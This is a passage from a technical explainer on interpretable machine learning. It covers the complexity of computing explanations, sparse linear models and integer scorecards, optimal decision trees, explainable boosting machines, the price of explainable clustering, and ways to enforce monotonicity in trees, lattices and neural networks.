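For the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and GradCAM reduce complexity by about a quarter and produce a gap of the same size. That part of the trade-off is true by definition, because the gap is estimated as the change in complexity. The measure can also miss errors, since two maps with equally fine detail may highlight different parts of an image.

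The last two columns show what happened when Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with a rounded version before training. The plain gradient became about half as complex, with no gap. Changing the model achieved more than smoothing the explanation afterwards. The experiment does not show how this change affects accuracy, because the researchers stopped training once networks reached a set accuracy, and the smooth ones generally learned more slowly.

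### How hard explanations are to compute

One kind of explanation, a sufficient reason, is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other features are. Suppose the lender uses its small tree to assess an applicant who has missed a payment, wants a large loan and has high debts. The missed payment and the large loan are a sufficient reason for refusal. So are the large loan and the high debts, because the tree's output would be a refusal even if she had not missed a payment. The second reason does not correspond to any single path through the tree.

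Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to compute answers to such questions about yes-or-no models. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added global versions of the questions. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the output for every input. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no fast algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong.

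| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient for one input? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is this set sufficient for all inputs? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set for one input? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| What is the smallest sufficient set for all inputs? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that reverses one decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |

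Neural networks are never easier to explain than trees or linear models, which fits their reputation as black boxes. Trees are easier for some questions and linear models for others. To explain a single decision by a linear model, one can rank the applicant's features by how much they could shift the score and keep the largest until the rest can't reverse the decision. It is harder to find out whether a feature affects any decision at all. If a scorecard approves people with 100 points or more, a line worth one point can change someone's result only if the other lines can add up to exactly 99. Checking whether they can is a version of the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast solution.

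For trees and networks, the smallest sufficient set is easier to find for the whole model than for a single decision. One decision can have very many minimal reasons, meaning sufficient sets from which nothing can be removed. If a model approves anyone with at least 20 good marks out of 40, and an applicant has all 40, then any 20 of her marks are a minimal reason, which makes about 138 billion minimal reasons. In general, minimal reasons can differ in size, so a search for the smallest may have to consider a great many.

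Bassan and colleagues prove that there is exactly one minimal set of features for the whole model. A computer can find it by starting with all the features and removing, in any order, each one that the rest make unnecessary. For a tree, checking whether a feature is unnecessary only requires comparing pairs of leaves. For a network, each check is hard, but one per feature is enough, and software for verifying networks can sometimes do these checks.

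This global answer is easy to obtain partly because it contains so little information. The unique set is every feature that can change the decision for at least one possible input. For the model with 40 marks, it is all 40. For the lender's small tree, it is missed payments, loan size and debts, but it leaves out the thresholds, the direction of each feature's effect and how the questions depend on each other. The set also includes any feature that matters only for a contradictory record that no real applicant could have.

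Barceló and colleagues do not claim that interpretability should be defined by speed of computation, and an answer computed quickly can still be useless to a reader. The features missing from the global list are more useful to know than those on it. If gender is missing, changing only an applicant's gender can never change the decision, although other columns may still act as substitutes for it.

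## How are sparsity and additive structure imposed?

Instead of explaining a model after training, an analyst can restrict the training so that it only produces models people can read. Rudin, Chen and colleagues put the general recipe in one line:

$$\min_{f}\ \ \text{error}(f) + C \times \text{complexity}(f) \qquad \text{subject to any fixed constraints on } f$$

The error is measured on the training data, and complexity might be the number of terms or leaves. The constant $C$ sets how much extra error the analyst will accept for a simpler model. A fixed constraint might limit the model to five terms.

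Finding the best sparse model is the hard part. A forest of 500 trees still works well if many of its questions are poorly chosen, because the other trees make up for them. A tree with only three questions can't make up for a bad one, so the training algorithm has to find three very good ones.

### Few terms in a linear model

Suppose the lender wants a linear model that uses only a few of its forty columns. Ordinary training gives nearly every column a non-zero weight. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds a penalty on the total size of the weights:

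$$\min_{w}\ \ \text{error}(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The alternative is to limit the number of terms directly:

$$\min_{w}\ \ \text{error}(w) \qquad \text{subject to at most } k \text{ of the } w_j \text{ being non-zero}$$

The lasso and a limit on the number of terms both give sparse models, but the lasso also changes the weights that remain. Take four uncorrelated columns on the same scale, with best-fitting weights of 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4. With squared error, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. To leave only two columns, it has to subtract 0.5, which gives weights of 1.5 and 0.7. A limit of two terms leaves them at 2.0 and 1.2. The added error is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in all four weights, which is 0.41 for the limit and 0.91 for the lasso. To leave only one column, the lasso has to subtract 1.2, which reduces the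 largest weight from 2.0 to 0.8.

The distortion is therefore worst for very sparse models, which are the easiest to read. An analyst can refit the model without the penalty on the columns the lasso selected, but if the original columns are correlated, the lasso may have selected the wrong ones.

The lasso is fast to fit because its objective is convex, meaning that it has no false minimum where a search could get stuck, so a computer can keep moving downhill. Limiting the number of terms directly makes the problem non-convex and NP-hard. There are 658,008 ways to choose five columns from forty, and about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten from 200.

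In practice the lasso often does well enough. On 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that the lasso used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. With squares and products of the columns added, the lasso became more accurate but used many more terms.

### Scorecards with whole-number points

Doctors and parole boards often want a model they can add up by hand, so the weights have to be small whole numbers. CHADS₂, a widely used score for stroke risk, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A panel of experts chose those points. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm instead. Its scorecard, shown next, was trained on the records of biopsy patients and estimates the risk that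 a breast lesion is malignant.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

| Total score | −7 | −5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 22.8% | 35.2% | 50.0% | 64.8% |

A 67-year-old with an oval, sharply defined lesion scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, so her risk is 13.8%. With the same lesion at 50, she would score −7 and have a risk of 6.0%.

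Liu and colleagues show why the obvious way to make such a card, running the lasso and rounding the weights, works badly. For example, weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first three features now count equally, and the last three are dropped, although their weights add up to 0.85, about the same as the second feature's.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed a method called RiskSLIM that searches the whole-number scorecards directly. It minimises

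$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \times (\text{number of non-zero terms})$$

where $s_i$ is person $i$'s total score, including a constant, and $y_i$ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first part is the logistic loss, which is largest when the model is confident and wrong. $C_0$ is the price of a term, so a feature stays on the card only if it lowers the loss by at least that much. Each feature gets a whole number of points, for example between −5 and 5. Users can add rules of their own, such as "include 'male' or 'female' but not both".

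With ten features and eleven possible point values for each, there are about 26 billion scorecards. RiskSLIM uses branch and bound to avoid checking them all. It first allows fractional points, which makes the problem much easier. If the best fractional solution gives a feature 2.4 points, RiskSLIM divides the problem into cards that give it at most 2 points and cards that give it at least 3, and solves each part in the same way. No whole-number card in a part can beat that part's best fractional solution, so RiskSLIM can discard the part if it has already found a whole-number card at least as good as that solution.

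Calculating the loss takes a pass through all the data, so RiskSLIM replaces it with a set of cutting planes, which are flat surfaces that touch the loss from below. These take much less computation to evaluate. Because they never rise above the true loss, the lower bounds they give on it remain valid.

The search also produces a certificate. At any point, the objective can improve by at most the gap between the best card found and the lowest remaining bound. When the gap reaches zero, no other card that obeys the rules has a better objective on the training data. If a certified card predicts poorly, the user knows that a better search would not help and that the rules may be too strict. If a card made by rounding predicts poorly, the user can't tell whether a better search would help or the rules are too strict.

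Certifying that a scorecard is optimal can take hours. On an artificial data set with 50,000 records and 20 features, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the best objective after 9 minutes, found the best scorecard after almost four hours, and then needed more time to narrow the optimality gap.

FasterRisk gives up the certificate and usually finishes in minutes. It has three steps:

1. It adds features one at a time, allowing fractional weights between −5 and 5. After each addition it keeps the ten best models and tries to extend all of them. This guards against a first choice that looks good but leads nowhere.
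2. It swaps single features in the best model for others and keeps every version whose loss is at most 30% higher.
3. It multiplies each version's weights by up to 20 different numbers and rounds them one by one, each time choosing the weight and direction that should do least harm. It then keeps the multiplier with the lowest loss.

The last step gives whole-number points more precision. With a multiplier $m$ and a constant $w_0$, the card's risk is

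$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score} + w_0)/m}}$$

The risks on the breast card correspond to $w_0 = -2$ and an $m$ of about 3.27, so the 4 points for an irregular shape act as a weight of 4/3.27, or 1.22. RiskSLIM would have to replace this weight with a whole number. Users never see the division because the risk table already includes it.

On six data sets, FasterRisk's cards had higher AUCs than RiskSLIM's. RiskSLIM's certificates cover only cards without a multiplier, so this result does not contradict them. RiskSLIM also often ran out of time. In 15 minutes, it could not finish cards with more than two features on the COMPAS re-arrest data, or more than one on the FICO credit data.

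FasterRisk also gives users a choice of cards. A second breast card drops the item for oval shape and adds one point for being 45 or over. Its AUC on new patients is 0.859, versus 0.853 for the first. Both cards belong to the same Rashomon set, so a doctor can choose the one that makes more medical sense.

### Greedy trees and optimal trees

Standard tree algorithms such as CART are greedy. They try every question, keep the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeat this within each branch. They may cut branches back afterwards, but they never replace a bad early question with a better one.

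Suppose the lender makes loans in dollars and euros to people who earn dollars or euros. Borrowers default if their loan and income are in different currencies, and repay otherwise. The four combinations are equally common. Half of the dollar loans default and so do half of the euro loans, so asking about the loan's currency seems useless, and so does asking about the income's currency. A greedy algorithm will stop, or pick another column that looks helpful by chance, although asking both questions would predict every default. This pattern is called exclusive-or, because the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds.

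Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced GOSDT, an algorithm that judges whole trees by

$$R(\text{tree}) = \text{error} + \lambda \times (\text{number of leaves})$$

The table applies this to the currency example with $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Tree | Error | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 50% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Loan currency | 50% | 2 | 0.52 |
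| Loan currency, then income currency on one branch | 25% | 3 | 0.28 |
| Loan currency, then income currency on both branches | 0% | 4 | 0.04 |

The first question makes the objective worse on its own and helps only once the others are added. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a tree with one more leaf scores better only if its error is more than one percentage point lower, which means at least 51 fewer mistakes on the lender's 5,000 past applications. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, six fewer would be enough.

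Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches on Monk 2, a classic artificial test problem. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 69.4% of new cases correctly, while GOSDT's had nine leaves and classified 73.2% correctly.

### How bounds shorten the search

GOSDT builds trees in stages. At each stage, some leaves are final and others are open, meaning that the algorithm may still split them. GOSDT calculates the lowest objective a partial tree could lead to by treating its open leaves as if they will make no mistakes. Suppose the best complete tree so far has an error of 15% and six leaves, so its objective is 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21. If a partial tree has four leaves, and the final ones already misclassify 18% of all borrowers, its objective will be at least 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. GOSDT can therefore discard it and every larger tree grown from it.

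The leaf penalty allows other shortcuts. Once the search has found a tree with an objective of 0.21, no tree with 21 or more leaves can improve on it, even if it makes no mistakes. Splitting a leaf that misclassifies fewer than 1% of all borrowers can't lower the objective, because the penalty for the extra leaf would exceed any reduction in error. GOSDT also reuses its results. People with missed payments and high debts form the same group whichever question comes first, so GOSDT works out how to divide them only once.

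Even so, the problem is NP-hard, and the number of possible trees can be enormous. A full tree three questions deep contains seven questions, so forty yes-or-no columns allow roughly 160 billion such trees. Numerical columns increase the number much further, because each possible threshold acts as a separate yes-or-no column. If past applicants reported 3,000 different incomes, income alone has 2,999 thresholds, and the number of trees rises to about $2 \times 10^{24}$.

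Some algorithms save time by ignoring any threshold between two neighbouring values with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set with two features where this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

The bounds are also too optimistic. In noisy data no small tree will get every borrower right, yet the algorithm has to allow for that possibility until it has ruled it out. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* that an algorithm may find the best tree and then take a long time to prove that it is the best. They speed up the search with guesses from a black box, an ensemble of trees that they train first. They consider only the thresholds the ensemble uses. If it misclassifies 12% of some group of borrowers, they also assume that a small tree will do no better on that group,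 whereas GOSDT would have allowed for 0% error.

These guesses cut the running time by several orders of magnitude, but a bad guess can eliminate the best tree. McTavish and colleagues prove that, after thresholds are discarded, the best remaining tree's objective on the training data is at most the original ensemble's error plus $\lambda$ for every leaf of the smallest single tree that copies the reduced ensemble's outputs. The pruned trees that Vidal and colleagues extracted from small forests had 33 leaves on average. For a copy of that size, the limit is 33 percentage points above the ensemble's error when $\lambda$ is 0.01, which is almost no guarantee, and 3.3 points when $\lambda$ is 0.001.

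*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen methods, including the GOSDT software that McTavish and colleagues released, on 216 data sets. GOSDT took about a hundred times as long to train as standard decision trees. The study uses the term "interpretability tax" for the extra computing time that methods need to find sparser or smoother models. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes than the standard trees but were slightly less accurate, so the large gain in accuracy on Monk 2 is not typical.

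Imposing these constraints slows training but not the use of the trained model. A lender that retrains its model once a month would hardly notice the delay, but it matters more to an analyst who wants to try twenty sets of constraints in an afternoon.

### Additive models, one feature at a time

A tree with nine leaves can give at most nine different outputs, which is crude for something like age or income. Additive models can follow such features much more closely. Among the most widely used is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which has the form

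$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $P$ is a short list of selected pairs of features. If the outcome is yes or no, the score is converted to a probability as in logistic regression.

An EBM learns its curves by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. Suppose the lender wants to predict what percentage of each loan it will lose. The average loss is 10%, but it is 18% for the third of borrowers whose debts exceed 40% of income, and 6% for the rest. Training then goes as follows:

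1. The model starts by predicting 10% for everyone.
2. It fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using debts alone. If the tree splits at 40%, the average error is +8 points above the threshold and −4 below it.
3. It adds a small fraction of this correction to the curve for debts. With a fraction of 1%, the curve rises by 0.08 above the threshold and falls by 0.04 below it.
4. It recalculates the errors and does the same for income, then for each of the other columns.
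5. It returns to debts and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

Each step is so small that no column gets most of the credit just for coming first. At the end, the model adds up all the trees for debts into a single staircase-shaped curve. An EBM can therefore contain as many trees as a large forest and still be readable. The forest's trees do not combine in this way because each one splits on several columns.

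Additive structure does not make a model sparse. As Rudin, Chen and colleagues point out, boosting tends to use every feature, so the lender would have forty curves to inspect. To get fewer or smoother curves, an analyst also has to add a penalty.

### What a sum of curves cannot represent

The currency example defeats every purely additive model. Write 1 for euros and 0 for dollars, with $x_1$ for the loan and $x_2$ for the income. If $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$, then

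$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)$$

because both sides equal $2\beta_0 + f_1(0) + f_1(1) + f_2(0) + f_2(1)$. But if 1 stands for a default, the left side should be 0 + 0 and the right side 1 + 1. The best an additive model can do, measured by squared error, is to predict ½ for everyone. A cut-off does not help either. If both mismatched groups scored above it and both matched groups below it, the right side would be larger than the left.

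A single pair term solves the problem. With $\beta_0$ set to ½ and both curves flat, $f_{12}$ needs to be +½ when the currencies differ and −½ when they match. This term can be drawn as a heatmap with four squares. A column recording whether the currencies differ would also work, just as a single well-chosen question was enough for the parity function.

Forty columns form 780 pairs, too many to inspect, so the method behind the EBM selects a few. It first fits the single curves, then ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error. The currency pair would rank first, since all of the error remains after the single curves are fitted and the pair removes it. The training algorithm then fits the chosen pairs by boosting, as it did the single features.

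How much pairs help depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested EBMs with and without them. On hourly bicycle rentals, pairs cut the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4, because the busy hours on working days differ from those on days off. On census data about income, they raised the AUC only from 0.928 to 0.929.

Including pairs of features also makes a model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* notes that a prediction no longer divides into one contribution per feature, and that no single plot shows what a feature does. In one model of the bicycle data, a reader had to combine a curve with seven heatmaps to see the effect of the hour.

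Two recent methods try to recover some of this readability. The first, from the same paper, replaces heatmaps with separate curves. On the bicycle data, it closed 83% of the gap in error between a model without pair terms and one with them. In the second, Koike uses only pair terms shaped like a single smooth hill or hollow, arguing that the heatmaps an EBM learns are often too irregular to check against what experts know. With fifteen of these terms, the error on bicycle rentals was 66.0, which closes about two-thirds of the gap.

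### How a readable curve exposed a dangerous pattern

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. Hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to more than offset the added risk. A hospital that relied on this pattern to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that produced it. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it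 had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to these records in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model that included terms for pairs of features. This model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but now the effect appeared in its own graph, so a doctor could notice it and an analyst could change that term without changing the rest of the model.

Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern. The graph showed a lower risk for asthma just as it showed every other effect, so it took medical knowledge to see that this one was dangerous. Deleting the asthma column before training would have been a poor remedy, because the model could have learned part of the effect from related columns, such as inhaler prescriptions, where it would have been harder to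 see.

### The exact price of a constraint

Usually nobody can predict how much a structural constraint will worsen a model's performance, because it depends on the data. Mathematicians have answered the question precisely for one problem, sorting data into groups that people can describe.

Suppose the lender wants to divide its borrowers into $k$ clusters. The k-medians method chooses $k$ centres and assigns each borrower to the nearest one, aiming to minimise the total distance between borrowers and their centres. The distance between a borrower and a centre is the sum of their absolute differences on every feature. Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means*, point out that such clusters are hard to interpret. To find a borrower's cluster, a person has to calculate the borrower's distance to every centre, using every feature.

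A threshold tree is much easier to follow. Each question compares one feature with a number, and each of the $k$ leaves is a cluster, so $k - 1$ questions describe the whole clustering. But the tree will put some borrowers in a cluster whose centre is not the nearest. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio, over all possible datasets, of the cost of the best threshold tree to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering.

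A simple random algorithm comes close to the best possible guarantee. It starts with the centres of an ordinary k-medians clustering and lists every cut (a threshold on one feature) that separates at least two centres. It picks one of these cuts at random, with all thresholds equally likely, and splits the data there. It then repeats this within each part until every part has exactly one centre, which completes the tree.

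Two clusters are enough to show where the extra cost comes from. Suppose a borrower is at 0 on both of two features. Her own centre is at 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The other centre is at 0 on the first and 99 on the second. The cuts that separate the centres are the thresholds between 0 and 1 on the first feature and between 0 and 99 on the second, a total length of 100. There is a 99% chance that the cut falls on the second feature, in which case she stays with her own centre at a cost of 1. There is a 1% chance that it falls on the first, which separates her from her own centre and leaves her with the other at a cost of 99. Her expected cost is

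$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 99 = 1.98$$

or nearly double the original. If the other centre were farther away, the bad cut would be rarer but more expensive, and the expected cost would approach 2.

With more clusters, the same risk arises again and again. Suppose her own centre is at distance $d$ and all the others are at a much larger distance $D$, each along a different feature. While $j$ distant centres remain, the chance that the next cut separates her from her own centre is about $d/(jD)$. The mistake costs about $D$, so this stage adds about $d/j$ to her expected cost. Adding up the stages from $j = k - 1$ down to 1 gives a total of

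$$d\left(1 + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1}\right) = d\,(1 + H_{k-1})$$

where $H_{k-1}$ is the harmonic number, the sum of the fractions in the bracket. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, prove that no arrangement of centres is worse than this one. The random algorithm's expected cost is therefore never more than $1 + H_{k-1}$ times the cost of the clustering it started from. For ten clusters,

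$$1 + H_9 = 1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac17 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac19 \approx 3.83$$

For a hundred clusters the factor is about 6.18, so the price rises slowly.

The factor is exact for this algorithm, but another algorithm might do slightly better. Gupta and colleagues show that it could not do much better when $k$ is large, because for some data every threshold tree has a cost nearly $\ln k$ times that of the best unrestricted clustering, and the ratio between $\ln k$ and $1 + H_{k-1}$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* that a system of AI agents proved that an algorithm without random choices can achieve the same factor if either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

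These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that real data often allow much better trees. But unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tree whose total distance from borrowers to their cluster centers is less than about $\tfrac12 \ln k$ times that of the best tree. How much worse a tree is than an unrestricted clustering also depends heavily on how one measures the distances. The popular k-means method squares them, so a borrower in the wrong cluster adds far more to the total, and the worst-case ratio between the two totals grows at least in proportion to the number of clusters.

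## How is monotonicity imposed, and what does it cost?

Sparsity and additive structure make a model small or separable enough to read. Monotonicity promises much less, but it can be imposed on a model of any size. A model $f$ is monotone increasing in feature $i$ if raising that feature alone never lowers the output:

$$f(x) \le f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x_i \le x'_i \text{ and } x_j = x'_j \text{ for every } j \ne i$$

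The lender might require that the predicted risk of default never falls as debts rise and never rises as income rises, and leave the other columns unconstrained.

Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulations on credit scoring, insurance pricing and some clinical decisions require monotonic behaviour. An unconstrained model's predictions can dip where they should rise, so a borrower could lower her predicted risk by declaring more debt. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) warn in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that people could exploit such dips. In medicine, a rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk of death would have stopped a model from learning the dangerous pattern in the pneumonia records, but only through the asthma column.

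If the training method guarantees that earning more never leads to a refusal, a regulator doesn't have to check this by comparing paths through the model, whether it is one 500-leaf tree or thousands of trees. But she still doesn't know how much income matters or why a particular applicant was refused. The guarantee also holds only if everything else stays the same. If an applicant gets a pay rise by changing jobs, her predicted risk may go up because she hasn't been in her new job as long as she was in the old one.

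### Boosted trees

A boosted model is a sum of trees, and a sum of increasing functions is increasing, so the model is monotone if each tree is. When the algorithm considers a split on debts, it compares the outputs on the two sides and rejects the split if the high-debt side would get the lower risk. According to the *Monotonic Constraints* page in the documentation for XGBoost, a popular boosting library, this can eliminate every available split, leaving the group undivided.

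Rejecting bad splits isn't enough, because later splits on other features can break the order. Suppose a tree first splits borrowers at debts of 40% of income, with a risk of 30% below and 60% above. It then splits the high-debt group into people without a missed payment, whose risk is 50%, and people with one, whose risk is 80%. Low-debt borrowers with a missed payment have a true risk of 70%, and the algorithm needs an upper limit on its prediction for them. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) compares three rules for setting this limit in an example with these numbers.

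| Upper limit for low-debt borrowers with a missed payment | Limit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the first split | 45% | 45% |
| Lowest output anywhere on the high-debt side | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest output among high-debt borrowers with a missed payment | 80% | 70% |

All three rules guarantee a monotone tree, but the first two are stricter than necessary. The LightGBM library used the midpoint rule at the time. The second rule is about as fast as the midpoint rule, while the third can take up to twice as long because the algorithm has to track many more limits.

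A constrained split near the top of a tree restricts almost everything below it, but a greedy algorithm chooses splits without accounting for this. Auguste and colleagues therefore also penalised such splits. On census data about income, their best method's loss was up to 1% lower than with LightGBM's rule early in training, but only about 0.1% lower at the point where the loss was lowest. Later trees in a boosted model can correct much of an over-constrained tree's error.

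### Lattices

A lattice is a table of outputs at the corners of a box, with a formula that blends them in between. With two features scaled from 0 to 1, it has four numbers. We can reuse the risks from model A, which were 30% with neither problem, 30% with missed payments only, 40% with high debts only and 80% with both. If $x_1$ measures missed payments and $x_2$ measures debts, the lattice is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 30(1-x_1)(1-x_2) + 30\,x_1(1-x_2) + 40(1-x_1)x_2 + 80\,x_1x_2$$

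The function's slope with respect to debts is $10(1-x_1) + 50x_1$, which lies between 10 and 50 everywhere in the box. These bounds are the differences between values at neighbouring corners, 40 − 30 and 80 − 30. The training algorithm only has to keep the values at each pair of neighbouring corners in the right order to guarantee monotonicity at every point.

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) combines such a table with calibrators, curves made of straight segments that rescale each feature before it enters the table. A calibrator could make the step from 30% to 40% debt count for more than the step from 80% to 90%. The algorithm trains the curves and the table together, with order constraints on both.

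The number of corners doubles with every feature, so a single lattice for the lender's forty columns would have about 1.1 trillion. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that the usual remedy is an ensemble of smaller lattices. Deep lattice networks stack several layers of these, and *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) describes how each layer takes the previous layer's monotone outputs as monotone inputs. One small lattice is easy to read, but a deep network of them is a black box, even though it is guaranteed to be monotone.

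### Non-negative weights and the square root

Each unit of an ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies an activation function to the total. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, then raising an input can't lower any unit's output, so it can't lower the network's output either. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) keeps the weights non-negative by using their absolute values, so training can adjust the underlying numbers freely. For a feature that should lower the output, one reverses the sign of the input.

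Requiring non-negative weights fails badly with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because the network can then represent only convex functions, however large it is. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function, so every layer's outputs are convex.

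The square root, which rises more and more slowly, is increasing but not convex. Suppose a convex network $N$ stays within $c$ of $\sqrt{x}$ everywhere between 0 and 1. Convexity requires

$$N\!\left(\tfrac14\right) \le \tfrac34 N(0) + \tfrac14 N(1) \le \tfrac34 c + \tfrac14(1 + c) = \tfrac14 + c$$

But $\sqrt{1/4}$ is ½, so $N(\tfrac14)$ must be at least $\tfrac12 - c$. Both bounds can hold only if $c$ is at least 1/8, the figure Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) give for this example in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*. The straight line $x + \tfrac18$ achieves an error of 1/8, so even a network with a billion units can do no better. Diminishing returns are common in practice. An extra $1,000 a year probably improves a borrower's prospects more at an income of $20,000 than at $200,000, and a credit score of this form couldn't reflect that.

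Researchers used to avoid the problem with activations that flatten out at both ends, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. These can make training very slow, because a unit on a flat part barely responds to changes in its weights. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that flattening at one end is enough if the end alternates from layer to layer. ReLU is flat on the left. Its reflection, $-\text{ReLU}(-z)$, is flat on the right. Putting one after the other gives

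$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(-z)\big)$$

which is 0 for $z$ below −1, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 for $z$ above 0. This ramp is neither convex nor concave, and multiplying $z$ by a large number turns it into a near-vertical step. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers with non-negative weights and alternating activations can fit any finite set of monotone data, and can therefore approximate any monotone function.

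Another version of the result uses plain ReLU but makes every weight zero or negative. Each layer then reverses direction, so a network with an even number of layers is increasing overall, and the reversals have the same effect as alternating the flat side. Networks with non-positive weights can therefore approximate every monotone function, while those with non-negative weights are limited to convex functions. For training, Sartor and colleagues used the sign of each weight to set which side is flat, so they didn't have to restrict the weights.

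### When monotone functions need enormous monotone networks

Mikulincer and Reichman study networks of threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted total reaches some level and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender approves an applicant with one guarantor and one month's savings (1,1), but refuses applicants with two guarantors and no savings (2,0) or no guarantor and two months' savings (0,2). These decisions are monotone because none of the three applicants has at least as many guarantors and at least as much savings as another. Suppose the lender also refuses applicants with no guarantor and no savings (0,0).

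A network with one layer of threshold units and a weighted sum at the end can't reproduce these four decisions if its weights are non-negative. Take any unit that is on for (1,1) but off for (0,0), with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If $w_1 \ge w_2$, then $2w_1 \ge w_1 + w_2$, so the unit is also on for (2,0). Otherwise, by the same argument, it is on for (0,2). Every unit that raises the balanced applicant's score therefore also raises the score of a lopsided one, so the network can't approve the balanced applicant while leaving both lopsided applicants at zero.

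Mikulincer and Reichman use only the first three points, but their proof leaves out the constant that the last layer may add. With a constant of −1, two units that detect $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_2 \ge 1$ fit those three points, so the fourth point is needed. Another layer solves the problem, because a unit in it can switch on only when both detectors are on.

They also prove that four layers are enough to fit any monotone data set with any number of features. The first layer compares each of the applicant's features with those of every past applicant. The second finds the past applicants whom she matches or beats on every feature. The third and fourth output the highest score that any of those people received. For 5,000 past applicants and forty columns, this takes 210,000 units. If the points are placed on a fine enough grid, the same construction approximates any continuous monotone function,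 although the number of units grows exponentially with the number of features.

Approximating some monotone functions takes exponentially many units in a monotone network but not in an ordinary one. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of $d$ inputs that an unrestricted threshold network can approximate as closely as desired with a number of units polynomial in $d$. But a network with non-negative weights needs at least $e^{d^\alpha}$ units, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, to keep its error below ½ everywhere.

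The proof uses a result from the theory of logical circuits. Éva Tardos found a monotone function of graphs that small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute, but that requires exponentially many gates without NOT. A modest number of AND and OR gates can replace a threshold unit with non-negative weights. A small monotone network for Tardos's function could therefore be converted into a small circuit without NOT, so no such network exists. Mikulincer and Reichman then extend the function from yes-or-no inputs to every value in between by treating each input as the probability of a yes and averaging the function's outputs.

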